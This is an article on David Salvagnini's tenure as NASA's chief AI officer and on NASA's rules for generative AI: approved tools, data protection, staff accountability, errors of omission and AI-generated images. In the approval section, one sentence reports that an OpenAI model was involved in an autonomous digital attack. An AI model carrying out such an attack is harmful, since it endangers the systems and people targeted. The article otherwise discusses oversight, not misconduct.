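# David Salvagnini on Responsible Use of Generative AI at NASA

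## NASA's early caution and the job Salvagnini took on

David Salvagnini is an American technology official who became NASA's chief data officer in June 2023 and its first chief artificial intelligence officer in May 2024. He held both posts until November 2025. Much of what he said in public in those years concerned how NASA's ordinary staff should use generative AI at work, including which tools and data to use and who is responsible for the results.

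Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or other material on request. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT use large language models, the kind that produces text. Developers train such a model on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, by having it predict the next word or piece of a word and adjusting it when it predicts badly. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. The answer is usually fluent and often right, but this basic procedure does not check it against the facts. A public chatbot runs on its owner's computers, so whatever an employee types into it leaves the employer's systems.

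NASA had used other kinds of AI for years. The Perseverance rover plots its own path around rocks on Mars, and at one NASA centre cameras and image-recognition software count the free parking spaces. In January 2023 NASA had more AI uses on the public record than any other federal agency, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023). Salvagnini thought this experience was only a limited guide to generative AI. In a mid-2024 interview, Federal News Network's *Meet something new for NASA*, he said the agency had gained it "in very well-tested circumstances", with long engineering trials or scientific peer review behind each system, but nobody had done that for a chatbot "in the hands of every employee".

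### Salvagnini's career

Salvagnini came to NASA from military and intelligence computing. He spent 21 years in the Air Force as a communications and computer systems officer. He retired in May 2005 and that month became a civilian employee of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the US military. His posts there included chief data officer and technical director in the chief information office, according to his NASA biography, *David Salvagnini*. On one assignment, he was responsible for moving more than 57,000 people at two intelligence agencies onto a shared computing system. He also supported the introduction of AI at the Defense Intelligence Agency and helped develop methods for analysts using it to produce intelligence. His last job before NASA was chief architect in the office of the intelligence community's chief information officer, where he worked on data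 sharing between US agencies and with allied countries.

This might be where his later insistence on protected systems came from, though he did not make that connection in the 2024 interview.

He left NASA through the deferred resignation programme, a 2025 offer of some months of continued pay to federal employees who agreed to resign. Kevin Murphy took over both roles in an acting capacity on 30 November 2025. WebProNews, a news aggregator, has the dates wrong.

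### The argument over ChatGPT in early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by January NASA staff were asking for it. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, obtained more than 300 pages of their emails through a records request and made them public with its story *Inside NASA's deliberations over ChatGPT*. The story is undated but must be from 2024, after Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini that February and before October, the earliest NASA's next public list of AI uses could have appeared.

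In January 2023 Brandon Ruffridge, of the chief information officer's organisation at NASA's Glenn Research Center, complained that without ChatGPT, interns would be stuck with "less important tasks" and engineers and scientists would lose research time. Martin Garcia Jr., a data science lead at the Johnson Space Center, reported extensive interest in the tool the same month. David Kelldorf, Johnson's chief technology officer, wrote that many colleagues were "chomping at the bits to try it out".

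Ed McLarney, the agency's AI lead, gave the first answer informally. By mid-February he had been telling people that ChatGPT was not approved and that NASA data belonged only on NASA-approved systems. He suggested sending a message to the whole workforce, but it did not go out until May. In March he warned that delay would drive staff to use the tools without authorisation, and Salvagnini later made the same argument.

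Others thought the enthusiasm was the problem. Karen Fallon, who directed information, data and analytics services under the chief information officer, cautioned in March that the agency still had to follow its existing IT procedures, however keen people were. Martin Steele, who worked on data stewardship in her division, warned colleagues not to assume that ChatGPT had "intelligence" and stressed the human side of the work. In April Steven Crawford, a senior official for scientific data, raised the tool's potential to spread misinformation.

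Before any official rule existed, an AI researcher at the Goddard Space Flight Center asked whether a team could use its own GPT models on code that was already public. McLarney told the researcher to keep NASA email addresses out of personal OpenAI accounts, watch for leaks, and make sure the code and data were public and non-sensitive. When asked about this later, NASA called his response a preview of guidance the chief information officer had not yet issued, and added that it does not encourage employees to spend their own money on IT services for agency work.

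Meanwhile, a NASA Office of Inspector General audit of 3 May 2023 found that the agency was using three definitions of AI: one in a 2021 ethics framework, another in a 2022 plan and a third on an internal website. Staff told the auditors that they reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. NASA therefore had no dependable way to track its AI or its spending on it, and the auditors expected this to make any future federal security rules for AI harder to apply. They recommended a single definition and a way of classifying AI systems, and NASA's managers agreed in full or in part with the recommendations. The audit mentions chatbots only as examples, but it shows how AI was managed at the agency that had to write a rule for them.

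### Seaton's email and the first trial

On 22 May 2023, Jeff Seaton, NASA's chief information officer, who was responsible for its computer systems and their security, emailed the workforce about generative AI. He did not clear any public chatbot for use with sensitive data, meaning NASA information not approved for public release. His reasons included the storage of data in foreign countries, the accuracy of the answers, ethics, and intellectual property.

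Salvagnini inherited this caution. He joined NASA as chief data officer the following month and had no formal responsibility for AI until a year later.

Seaton's email began as a holding measure, but by September 2024 it had been NASA's working rule for sixteen months, perhaps longer than he intended. NASA drafted a fuller AI policy in 2023 but held it back to wait for federal directives, FedScoop reported. In its September 2024 compliance plan, NASA (2024) still described the email as "initial guidance", and its AI leaders were still referring to it when they advised staff.

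Seaton's restriction still allowed experiments on systems NASA could control. That summer the agency began its first trial of OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with dozens of staff and only public data. Azure mattered because Microsoft had just cleared a federal security review for it. FedScoop reported on the trial the week after that clearance. Carter (2023), in a Potomac Officers Club notice dated Monday 31 July, wrote that the clearance came on "Thursday", which was 27 July. FedScoop's story therefore dates from early August 2023, when Salvagnini had been at NASA for about two months.

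The testers had to work out what the models were good for. FedScoop later reported that the tasks NASA was considering included summarising documents and writing code. By then, the agency was also discussing a test of Gemini with Google. Using public data made the trial safe to start but limited what anyone could learn from it, because much of the office work at NASA involves non-public material.

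Other agencies were making similar decisions that summer, with different results. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, blocked public chatbots on its network and devices. Employees could apply for an exception for research relevant to their jobs, or for non-sensitive uses involving public data or general questions. GSA explained in its interim policy that a model can learn from what people type into it and later reveal it to someone else. The Environmental Protection Agency also blocked such tools, but one agency within the federal health department did not. NASA's position looks fairly ordinary by comparison. GSA restricted access more than NASA did, but the two agencies had similar rules on data. Even with an exception, GSA staff could not put nonpublic information into a public chatbot.

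Generative AI still spread quickly through government. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, counts 32 reported uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later.

Namrata Goswami, an independent space policy expert who read the emails for FedScoop, thought NASA's cautious policy "appeared to be reactive". In her view, the agency had no prior understanding of generative AI or of how it differed from a search engine, and lacked the security arrangements to use it. She added that this was true of nearly everyone at the time.

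She is clearly right about the order of events. Staff asked for ChatGPT in January, and the agency-wide answer came in late May. The charge of ignorance seems too strong, at least for the people writing the emails. Steele and Crawford had identified real weaknesses in the technology by April, and McLarney's conditions for the Goddard researcher were sensible. NASA had not made a decision, and it had no tool to offer in place of the one it was telling people not to use.

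NASA did not dispute the concerns in the emails. It called Fallon's "valid and relevant", and Jennifer Dooren, its deputy news chief, said the agency was working through them as it brought in new systems. Crawford told FedScoop that he was now satisfied with NASA's guardrails and had joined some of its generative AI projects. Greg Falco, who studies space infrastructure at Cornell University, credited NASA's successes to its extreme caution but thought it had to give more weight to the benefits, or industry and rival states would outpace it.

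### The executive order and the new post

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which the Federal Register (2023) printed two days later. He gave the White House budget office 150 days to issue guidance to agencies, and each agency a further 60 days to designate a chief AI officer. That officer would be primarily responsible for coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting AI innovation and managing the risks. Nearly everything Salvagnini later said reflects the last two duties.

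Biden also discouraged agencies from "imposing broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. They should instead restrict particular services based on specific risk assessments, write guidelines, and give staff access to secure tools, at least for experiments and for routine tasks with little bearing on people's rights. GSA's default block was closer to such a ban than Seaton's email was. Even so, the order meant that NASA had to do more than tell staff what they could not use, because the White House now expected agencies to provide secure tools.

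Salvagnini led the NASA group that studied how to respond. He told Federal News Network that the group weighed a separate chief AI officer against adding the role to his existing job, and found "a lot of synergy" in combining them because AI depends on prepared data. It was a little awkward for the group to favour expanding its own leader's job, but the reason was fair, and the group also recommended that NASA review the arrangement after six months and every year after that. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, named Salvagnini to the post in May 2024. According to NASA's announcement, Kate Calvin, the chief scientist, had been the acting official for responsible AI until then.

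In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order that had created the post of chief AI officer. His own order that month, also in the Federal Register, directed officials to review everything done under the old one. But the budget office's memorandum of 3 April 2025 again required every agency to have a chief AI officer, according to *White House mandates AI leadership at federal agencies* in Becker's Hospital Review.

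Salvagnini worked within the chief information officer's organisation, but other parts of it delivered IT services, so his title did not give him control of the tools. He described himself as the "functional advocate" for AI. When he talked about getting tools to staff, he was describing something he advocated alongside Seaton, who ran the systems.

Both men spoke at a staff meeting on AI later that May, a year after Seaton's email. Seaton said some employees were testing a large language model, which he expected to have a "FISMA moderate" rating by mid to late summer, according to GovExec's *NASA is working to onboard AI tools* (2024). FISMA is the federal information security law, and its ratings reflect how much harm a breach would do. A moderate rating would let staff start experimenting with some sensitive internal data, which the 2023 trial had excluded.

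Little more than a week into the job, Salvagnini talked mostly about bias, a model's tendency to give misleading or incomplete results because of the data behind it. He said officials were used to asking whether a new product was "safe from a cyber perspective" and now had to ask about bias too. He asked "do we really understand how they work" about the products NASA was buying from vendors, and whether the agency had tested them thoroughly. This concern is separate from leaks, since a system can keep NASA's data safe and still mislead the person using it. By that autumn, Salvagnini was also overseeing an update of the guidance Seaton had issued before he arrived.

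## Approved tools and the protection of NASA's data

Salvagnini wanted NASA to give its staff generative AI quickly, and data security was one of his main reasons. In his mid-2024 interview with Federal News Network, he argued that staff wanted these tools and that if NASA did not supply them, "people will find creative ways of using these tools" and NASA's data would end up in public services outside its control. Delay therefore increased the risk to the data. He preferred to offer the tools inside what he called the protected boundary, the systems under nasa.gov that NASA authorises and secures.

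In the same interview, Salvagnini said employees still had a responsibility to protect data, which meant keeping proprietary material out of tools that might not protect it. He was working with Seaton to speed up access, though he would not promise "the identical experience they have at home".

McLarney had given the same warning in March 2023, three months before Salvagnini arrived. In an email that FedScoop obtained, he told colleagues that moving slowly carried a "high risk of our customers going around us", presumably meaning NASA's own staff, and that the agency would have to clean up afterwards. Salvagnini may never have seen the email. IT managers have long made this case about all kinds of unapproved software, which they call shadow IT.

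### Evidence on unapproved use

Sign-ups at the Defense Department show that there is demand for approved AI tools. More than 1.7 million people had signed up for the department's approved services by September 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Dept opens use of three major AI tools for employees* (2026). The department had started with Google's Gemini the year before and had just added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The figure does not show how many of those people had been using public chatbots at work, or how many kept using the approved ones after signing up.

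It is harder to show that staff without an approved tool put sensitive data into a public one. Salvagnini gave no numbers in the interview. *Project Management and AI* (Salvagnini, 2025), a slide presentation dated 18 September 2025, includes a survey in which about 75% of respondents said they used tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini at home, at work or both. The slide does not identify the respondents, and its categories do not separate an employee who plans a holiday with ChatGPT from one who pastes in a contract. Nobody has measured the size of the problem, and NASA does not seem to have published an estimate. This part of the argument therefore rests mostly on the judgement of people who ran NASA's systems, which seems plausible.

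Providing employees with an approved tool does not prevent every leak. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, reported that sensitive material at the Department of Homeland Security was entered into the public version of ChatGPT. The department had not approved ChatGPT for its employees but had given them its own chatbot, DHSChat. An expert told the site that after such an upload, nobody can fully verify whether the service has kept the data, reused it or exposed it to others.

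NASA's own rules made Salvagnini's argument stronger than it would have been at GSA, which had blocked public chatbots, making it harder to paste a document into one from a work computer. NASA left the sites open, and in mid-2024 it still had no approved alternative for most staff. It could have blocked the sites too, but a block on its network would not have covered personal phones.

Approving tools too quickly is also risky. People will put a lot of sensitive data into a tool that NASA approves for it, so one mistake in assessing that tool could expose more data than scattered use of public chatbots would. Salvagnini was right that delay has drawbacks, but that does not establish how much checking is enough, and he wanted more checks.

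### How NASA approves a tool

At the May 2024 staff meeting, Seaton said NASA would apply its existing security process to generative AI. That process covers how sensitive the data is, where it goes, how it travels and what other systems the tool connects to.

A system first receives a FISMA rating, which is low if a breach would do limited harm, moderate if the harm would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The rating determines which security controls the system must have. Assessors then test the controls, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system to operate. For cloud services, a government-wide programme called FedRAMP does much of the assessment once, and each agency can reuse the results.

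Seaton said the government typically has to use data centres in the continental United States, while a company's ordinary product may run in data centres around the world. Agencies therefore wait for a separate government version, so staff could have a feature at home well before they had it at work, which he called "a little bit frustrating".

The wait may have shortened since then. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August that agencies could get GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest model, through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT. Each agency still has to decide whether to use it.

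In Aerospace America's *David Salvagnini, NASA's chief AI officer*, a 2024 interview, Salvagnini agreed that the established controls for bringing a tool inside the boundary were largely intact, and said that an AI risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, fitted them well. To cover what those controls missed, he said, NASA needed to test the AI itself and understand what went into it and why it gave a particular answer. It also had to check that the outputs were reliable and watch for model drift, a change in the system's behaviour over time that can make a tool worse after it has passed its assessment.

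He was particularly wary of vendors. He expected many to announce that the next update of a familiar product would use AI to do several new things, and his response was "That's nice, but how do we verify?" He gave the example of a small startup rushing out hiring software and assuring NASA that it was free of bias.

He was describing plans, and he did not say, for instance, how NASA would measure drift or what result would make it reject a product. But the gap he identified is real. Kelley noted that GPT-5.6 became available to agencies only weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous digital attack.

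### What staff could use in May 2024

NASA (2024) dates the meeting to 22 May, exactly a year after Seaton's email, and lists both men on the panel. The Elon Musk Podcast's *NASA will use AI in current and future spaceflight missions* (2024) carried the discussion with an automatic transcript that does not label the speakers. The speaker who explained the access rules can be identified as Seaton because he said he had "put out an agency policy on generative AI" the year before.

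Seaton told staff that NASA was not blocking public chatbots, and he encouraged them to experiment. They could use ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot on a home or NASA computer to plan something like a five-day trip to Mount Rainier. He told them not to enter sensitive NASA data, because once someone sends it, "It's not in your possession anymore". He thought experimenting would prepare staff for the approved tools to come, since the wording of a question greatly affects the answer.

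The language model NASA was testing had only a low rating at that point. Seaton expected it to receive a moderate rating by mid to late summer, but cautioned that it was an experiment for early adopters and not yet a production service.

It is unclear whether NASA met that date. In FedScoop's 2024 story on the emails, Jennifer Dooren of NASA still expected tools for sensitive data "soon". NASA's *Guidance* (2025) on AI in research with human subjects, which took effect on 4 February 2025, says the agency had not authorised generative AI "for widespread use on sensitive NASA data". This is only weak evidence of a long delay. The sentence may be out of date, because the first version dates from June 2024 and the only recorded change in the second is the removal of an appendix. The statement could also be true if a small group of testers was already using a moderate-rated system.

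### An illustration with wind-tunnel data

In an invented example, an engineer has two spreadsheets of wind-tunnel results and wants to ask which test runs in each look inconsistent with the others and what might explain it. NASA published the first set years ago. The second comes from last month's test of a company's new wing, and NASA has agreed to keep those results confidential.

| Where the engineer asks | Published results | Unreleased results |
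|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot, May 2024 | Yes | No |
| NASA's test system with a low rating | Yes, for testers | No |
| The same system with a moderate rating | Yes, for testers | Perhaps, depending on the kind of data |
| A tool NASA has approved for some sensitive data | Yes | Only if the approval covers this kind of data |

Removing the company's name from the second spreadsheet would not help much, because the company wants to protect the numbers. Even with no file attached, the question can reveal confidential information, for example if it describes the wing's shape and the speed at which it loses lift.

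The restriction doesn't hinder the engineer's work with published data. It affects only the unreleased results, which are probably the ones the engineer most needs help with this week, and Salvagnini expected people to get creative in such cases.

### The approved list in September 2025

By 18 September 2025, about sixteen months after the meeting, the advice to staff had changed. Salvagnini told project managers to start with the tools on NASA's list of approved generative AI products. He also suggested trying the AI features in software they already used, such as the project tracker Jira.

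The slides mention two assistants in particular. Microsoft's Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and other office programs, and its full version was due in October. ChatGSFC, a chatbot from the Goddard Space Flight Center, could find information, edit documents, write code and analyse data. Martin Garcia, who had reported the interest in ChatGPT at Johnson in January 2023, now led AI adoption on Salvagnini's team.

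NASA eventually did what Salvagnini had asked for. It is hard to say how much of this was his doing, because Seaton's organisation ran the systems and ChatGSFC began at Goddard. Element 84, the contractor that helped build ChatGSFC, writes in *What is ChatGSFC?* that NASA engineer Mike Biskach set up the first version using LibreChat, a free open-source program. The contractor then helped turn it into a service for the wider workforce.

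### What staff use in 2026

Element 84 says ChatGSFC has more than 7,000 users across NASA. That is a large number for an agency with about 18,000 employees, though it may include contractors, and the company benefits if the tool looks popular. ChatGSFC is available only inside NASA and offers models from several vendors. Users can upload files, store tables of data and build agents, which are assistants with standing instructions and access to chosen tools.

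GovCIO Media & Research's *From Strategy to Execution* reports that Cara Rose, who directs NASA's workplace and collaboration services, said the agency also uses Copilot to improve efficiency and safety for the team behind Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts to the Moon. Her statement does not establish that the full version reached everyone in October 2025. A NASA page on the agency's Science Cloud describes researchers using GitHub Copilot, a separate product that helps write code.

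The Johnson Space Center's Luna platform is a secure cloud environment that lets NASA work with outside AI providers without bringing them directly into its own systems. Troy LeBlanc, Johnson's chief information officer, described it in FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI* in May 2026. Luna processed about 19 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, in six weeks that spring. Much of the growth came from automated agents, including one that gathered data for deciding whether the Artemis II Moon mission was ready to fly, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were using Luna.

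The rules on data still resemble those of 2023. Kevin Murphy, Salvagnini's acting successor, said on a NASA (2026) podcast that the agency does not want controlled unclassified information or export-controlled data to leak into public models. Controlled unclassified information is material that law or policy requires agencies to protect even though it is not classified. ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that oversees the rules for such information, has issued guidance to all agencies on using it with AI.

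NASA now plans to offer a tool for some of this material. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reported in March 2026 that NASA's AI inventory for 2025 includes a chatbot planned for the Langley Research Center to help staff process controlled unclassified information. NASA's list of approved tools appears to be internal, so outsiders cannot check which data staff may enter into each tool.

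Other agencies have taken similar positions. The Department of the Interior (2026) allows sensitive data only in tools that run within an approved "trust boundary", a term very close to Salvagnini's. The federal health department allows sensitive data in versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that have FedRAMP's highest authorisation, according to a newsletter from the Indian Health Service (2026). Staff may not enter Social Security numbers or patient records even in those versions.

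### What a secure boundary does not solve

Salvagnini did not think securing data was enough, and his September 2025 slides listed "If we secure our data, our AI is secure" among "common myths." Element 84 warns that ChatGSFC's users can build an agent that sounds confident but is inaccurate, without knowing enough to notice the errors.

NASA can also lose an approved tool for reasons unrelated to its data. The 2025 inventory lists the Langley chatbot and a pilot chatbot at Goddard, probably ChatGSFC, as using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic. In early 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over military uses of its models, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products within six months. NASA told FedScoop it would comply. If the Goddard pilot was ChatGSFC, its choice of vendors should have made that easier, but in March it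 was not clear whether either chatbot had another model ready. By Salvagnini's reasoning, a gap in service would send some staff back to public tools. An old model could have the same effect, since people are more likely to look elsewhere when the approved tool is much worse than the one on their phone.

NASA also needs to limit which data its own employees can see. The boundary keeps outsiders out, but an employee working on one company's wing should not read a competitor's test results. Murphy said in the NASA podcast that the agency did not want people to see controlled data without a need to know.

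This has become more pressing since NASA decided to open up its data internally. In *Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI*, Cowing (2026) published a September note to staff in which Matt Anderson, the deputy administrator, complained that employees can wait weeks or months for data that NASA already has. Under his new directive, NASA will share data by default with authenticated staff who have an appropriate use for it, and apply the protections for controlled and export-restricted material at the point of access. A chatbot connected to that data would have to check who is asking before it answers. Each file would also need to be labelled correctly, because a chatbot can find and summarise a mislabelled document much faster than a person browsing folders.

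## Accuracy, missing information and who answers for the work

Under Salvagnini's rule, employees were accountable for any work they produced with AI. "The AI is not accountable for the outcome", he told a staff meeting in May 2024, as Wall (2024) reported in *Safety first*. He said the same of vendors who build AI into their products, according to the transcript on the Elon Musk Podcast.

He repeated the rule in several interviews that summer. He told Aerospace America that employees should choose a tool suited to the task and check that the output is accurate. He said they should also understand the data behind it, or at least roughly how the AI reached its result. This can be difficult with a commercial chatbot, because the developer may not disclose the training data.

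Otherwise the rule is fairly ordinary: a manager who signs a budget is responsible for the figures, even if a colleague or a spreadsheet produced them. NASA's science directorate takes the same approach with outside researchers. According to Marshall University's *NASA Guidance on the Use of Generative AI in Proposals and Reports*, teams that use AI in a proposal remain responsible for its accuracy and must cite the tool, its version, and when and how they used it.

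### "Assistive" and "augmented" intelligence

Salvagnini told the staff meeting he wished people would call the technology "assistive intelligence", because he saw it as a digital assistant that helps a person decide. By July he was using "augmented intelligence", as Hurley reported in *How NASA's new officer is helping to launch generative AI*, an interview for IT Brew. He used the term when describing a worry among NASA staff that people would accept a chatbot's responses without thinking critically about them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that President Trump signed an executive order in September 2026 telling federal agencies to call AI by a very different name, "super intelligence".

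At the meeting Salvagnini gave two examples of the judgement he wanted from staff. A hurricane forecast often shows several possible tracks, each from a different model, and forecasters compare them before deciding how confident to be. On his drive to work that morning, his navigation app had recommended one route and he had taken the second, because he knew how the traffic usually flowed. "We're not outsourcing our thinking to the AI", he said. Payload's *NASA Stresses Responsible Use of AI In Town Hall* also includes this line.

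Both comparisons make the task look easier than it often is. Forecasters can compare several models and find out within days where the storm went, and Salvagnini knew the roads. An employee who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually gets one answer and may never learn whether it was good. Asking a second chatbot would help a little, but if both search the same incomplete folder, they will probably miss the same things.

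### Why omissions worried him more

Staff had sent in questions about hallucinations, the false statements that generative AI sometimes presents as fact. Salvagnini thought these could be "somewhat obvious and more easily detected". He was more worried about errors of omission, in which the AI leaves out data that would have changed the answer. These are harder for a reader to catch because nothing on the page shows that data is missing.

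Salvagnini told Federal News Network that he had recently tried a prototype built by a colleague, deliberately asking it very broad questions, and had received narrow answers. He noticed because he knew enough about the subject to judge whether the answers were complete. He did not name the prototype, say how many questions he asked, or publish figures on how much the answers left out. In the IT Brew interview, he said that he had received incomplete answers from tools NASA was piloting, and that generative AI will always produce something grammatical.

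The tools he described to Hurley use a language model to answer questions about a collection of documents. Typically, the software searches the collection for the passages that best match the question and passes a limited number of them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. If the search misses a document, the answer will omit its contents but read just as smoothly.

### An invented example: 12 reports out of 40

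Suppose NASA holds 40 reports about one type of valve, and a project manager asks an approved chatbot what has gone wrong with the valve. The search finds 12 of the reports, all of which use the word "leak". The chatbot correctly writes that the valve leaked slightly in 12 tests, that technicians replaced the seal each time, and that the leaks then stopped.

Of the 28 reports the search missed, 25 describe similar leaks in different words. The other three come from cold-chamber tests in which the valve stuck shut. If the manager is choosing a valve for a lunar lander, which has to survive extremely cold nights, those three reports could reverse the decision. Checking the answer against the 12 reports the search found would reveal no mistake, but an engineer who had worked on the valve would probably ask about the cold tests straight away.

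The contents of the missing reports matter more than their number. If the search had found 37 reports and missed only the three from the cold chamber, the answer would have been just as misleading.

### Questions, data and checking

Salvagnini's first remedy was to ask better questions. In *Prompting NASA's New AI Chief, David Salvagnini*, a June 2024 interview with Payload, he said staff had to learn how to prompt these tools because errors can come from questions that "just are not well formed". By September 2025, his slides for project managers recommended a prompt with four parts: who the user is, the background, the task and the format of the answer. In the sample prompt, an administrator asks for a three-day agenda for a new team's first meeting.

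This is good advice for getting a usable draft, but none of the four parts involves asking the tool which documents it searched or what it left out. The manager in the valve example could have asked about failures at low temperatures, but only if they already suspected that temperature mattered. Likewise, narrower questions might have drawn fuller answers from the prototype in Salvagnini's own test, but he could write them because he knew what was missing.

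Salvagnini also wanted staff to know their data. He told the staff meeting that summarising the transcript of one meeting is easy because the data set is so narrow. Drawing a conclusion from a large collection is much harder, and he wanted people to ask where the data came from and whether it was accurate and complete. If they could not confirm this, they should have less confidence in the result. In his slides, he called data "of known origin" critical for AI and listed as a myth the idea that NASA mainly needs more data.

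According to the same slides, NASA lacked consistent data governance and had no agency-wide view of its data. An employee searching many NASA collections in 2025 would often have been unable to tell whether the data was complete. Even complete data would not have helped the manager in the valve example, because NASA had all 40 reports and the search missed most of them.

The remaining remedy is checking, and the slides include the instruction to "always fact check and verify the work". To notice omissions, the person checking needs to know the subject, as Salvagnini did when he tried the prototype. Kate Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, said at the staff meeting that people notice a bad autocorrection because they know which word they meant, but a generated paragraph outside their expertise still needs a review. Checking by someone who knows the subject is probably the best remedy, but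 also the hardest to arrange, because those people are usually busy.

### Can a non-expert catch an omission?

Even the errors that Salvagnini considered easier to spot get past many people. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used an AI assistant to find information in videos. When the assistant gave false but plausible answers, up to 51.3% of participants with long videos accepted them without checking the video. Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed when the answers were false. The experiment did not test omissions, but people who do not check an answer against a video are unlikely to search the video for what the answer left out.

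*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites three audits in which people checked medical notes that AI had written from consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors, so people can find omissions when they look for them with a record of what the note should contain. In the paper's own tests, AI judges read the transcript and the note and flagged problems. They did little better than chance on omissions, perhaps because the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. Restructuring the judges' task helped. A consultation is a much smaller source than a NASA archive, so these figures do not show how often NASA's tools leave things out.

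A non-expert can catch some omissions by counting. If the folder lists 40 reports on the valve and the answer cites 12, the manager can see that 28 are missing. Someone has to read those 28 to find out whether they matter, and by then the chatbot has saved much less time. If only three reports are missing, the manager may reasonably decide not to read them.

Accountability helps here if it changes what people do beforehand. A manager who expects to answer for the choice of valve has a reason to count the reports, ask an engineer, or avoid using the chatbot for a question that needs a complete answer. But if the manager has done everything reasonable and still can't tell that information is missing, the rule only determines who is blamed.

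The people who run the tool, unlike its users, can test it with questions for which they already have the full list of relevant documents, and measure how many it finds. Salvagnini told Hurley that testing should include checking that results are complete and consistent, and he told Aerospace America that contractors share responsibility for the AI they use in their work for NASA. Sharing responsibility is more sensible than his flat statement to staff that vendors are not accountable. An employee should be responsible for the report, but NASA and its vendors are much better placed to find out that a search tool misses two of every three relevant documents.

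### Images, copyright and fakes

Errors in pictures are often easier to see. Salvagnini, who had tried OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, told Payload that the American flag on an astronaut's suit might have too few stars or stripes, which anyone who knows the flag can check by counting. He said NASA had to set a high standard for any image carrying its brand, and NASA's creative staff were worried about quality and about relying too much on these tools.

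Copyright is harder to check. Salvagnini pointed out to Aerospace America that someone who makes a picture with DALL-E does not necessarily know the sources of everything that went into it. Expertise helps less with this missing information than it does with the valve. An experienced illustrator might recognise a copied design, but could not list the images that the developer used for training.

At the staff meeting, the art director for NASA Science said that AI images falsely credited to NASA were appearing online and in stock libraries, and asked whether the agency planned to authenticate its own images. In the Elon Musk Podcast transcript, the person who replied, probably Salvagnini, said that AI was "pretty good at detecting" fakes for the moment because generated images carry a kind of footprint. He advised people to get NASA images from NASA itself, and said the agency would have to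 look at more sophisticated protections in future.

One of those he mentioned was hashing, which calculates a short code from a file. If NASA published the codes for its images, anyone could check whether a copy matched an original exactly. But resizing a genuine photograph would normally change its code, so a mismatch would not prove that the picture was fake. His advice to go to the source is sound for a careful picture editor but does little for someone who sees a fake on social media and has no reason to doubt it. He announced no plan that would have helped the art director.

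Two months later, he told Hurley that NASA was drafting language on what staff could and could not do with AI images. The agency's formal policy, *Policy on Use of Authentic, Human-created and Artificial Intelligence-Generated Media* (NID 1383.155), came from the Office of Communications and took effect on 15 September 2025. It does not mention the earlier draft, so it is unclear whether one led to the other. The policy made the chief AI officer responsible for implementing and enforcing it, and Salvagnini held that post for about eleven more weeks.

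The directive covers images, audio and video in NASA's scientific publications and other public material, including pictures that NASA buys or gets free from others. Staff should use authentic media where possible, but they may use AI when none exists or to show something a camera cannot capture. AI-generated media must carry a label, a permanent watermark and identifying data inside the file. If a person kept creative control and used AI only to assist, the work needs the label and the data but no watermark.

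Several of the rules deal with problems Salvagnini had raised. Staff must use approved tools and comply with copyright law, and an expert must review AI-generated media for scientific and technical accuracy. Staff may not use AI to imitate NASA personnel or to create scenes that people could mistake for real NASA activities. They need explicit approval from the head of communications or a delegate to put NASA's insignia in an AI image. The directive also covers sharpening a photograph, because software can add details such as extra rocks in a landscape.

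The directive requires expert review, Salvagnini's best remedy, but weakens it by letting experts review media they generated themselves. A second person would be more likely to notice what the first forgot. The directive also cannot stop outsiders from making fakes, though NASA restricts AI-generated media showing its insignia on NASA's own social media channels.

Three days after the directive took effect, Salvagnini's slides opened with a picture credited to Copilot, with the prompt printed beside it. This gives the audience more information than a label alone would, but it does not replace the watermark and file data that the directive requires for public material.

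The directive was set to expire on 15 September 2026, and it is not clear whether NASA has extended or replaced it. It exempted internal material and text-only documents, including reports, emails and articles. A NASA illustrator who published an AI-generated picture of the valve would have had to label it and have an expert review it, but the directive required neither for the chatbot's written answer about the valve.

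## Training, shared rules and the balance with innovation

Salvagnini told Aerospace America in 2024 that he had "pitched the role" of chief AI officer as both meeting the Biden administration's requirements and doing what was best for NASA. He thought few people would rally around "Hey, we've got to comply with something", but that people would be more willing to work with an office that helped them adopt AI and equipped them to do it responsibly.

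He needed their goodwill, because he did not run NASA's IT systems and its centres are used to making their own decisions. He told Innovation News Network that some staff wanted to go "at full speed" with AI while others were quite reserved, and that NASA would "balance innovation with prudent risk management". That phrase could describe almost any decision, so the training and rules he set up are a better guide to what he meant.

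### Mission AI and office AI

Salvagnini was cautious about office chatbots partly because they had not undergone the engineering trials or peer review behind NASA's older AI. He told Hurley that he found launch vehicle testing "quite impressive", given how many variables a vehicle faces on any given day, but that validating generative AI was "quite different".

One likely reason is that rover software has a narrow job, so engineers can decide before launch what would count as a failure. A chatbot might be asked about a budget and then a contract, and nobody can test it on every question in advance. Someone has to check each answer, and under Salvagnini's rule that was the employee. Training therefore had to provide some of the protection that testing provides on a mission, and he told Aerospace America that equipping the workforce would be his "primary focus".

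He compared this training to the yearly course that teaches federal employees to recognise phishing emails. The comparison works for data protection, where the rule is simple enough to memorise, but it is weaker for accuracy, because an hour's course can't teach someone to judge whether an answer about valves is complete.

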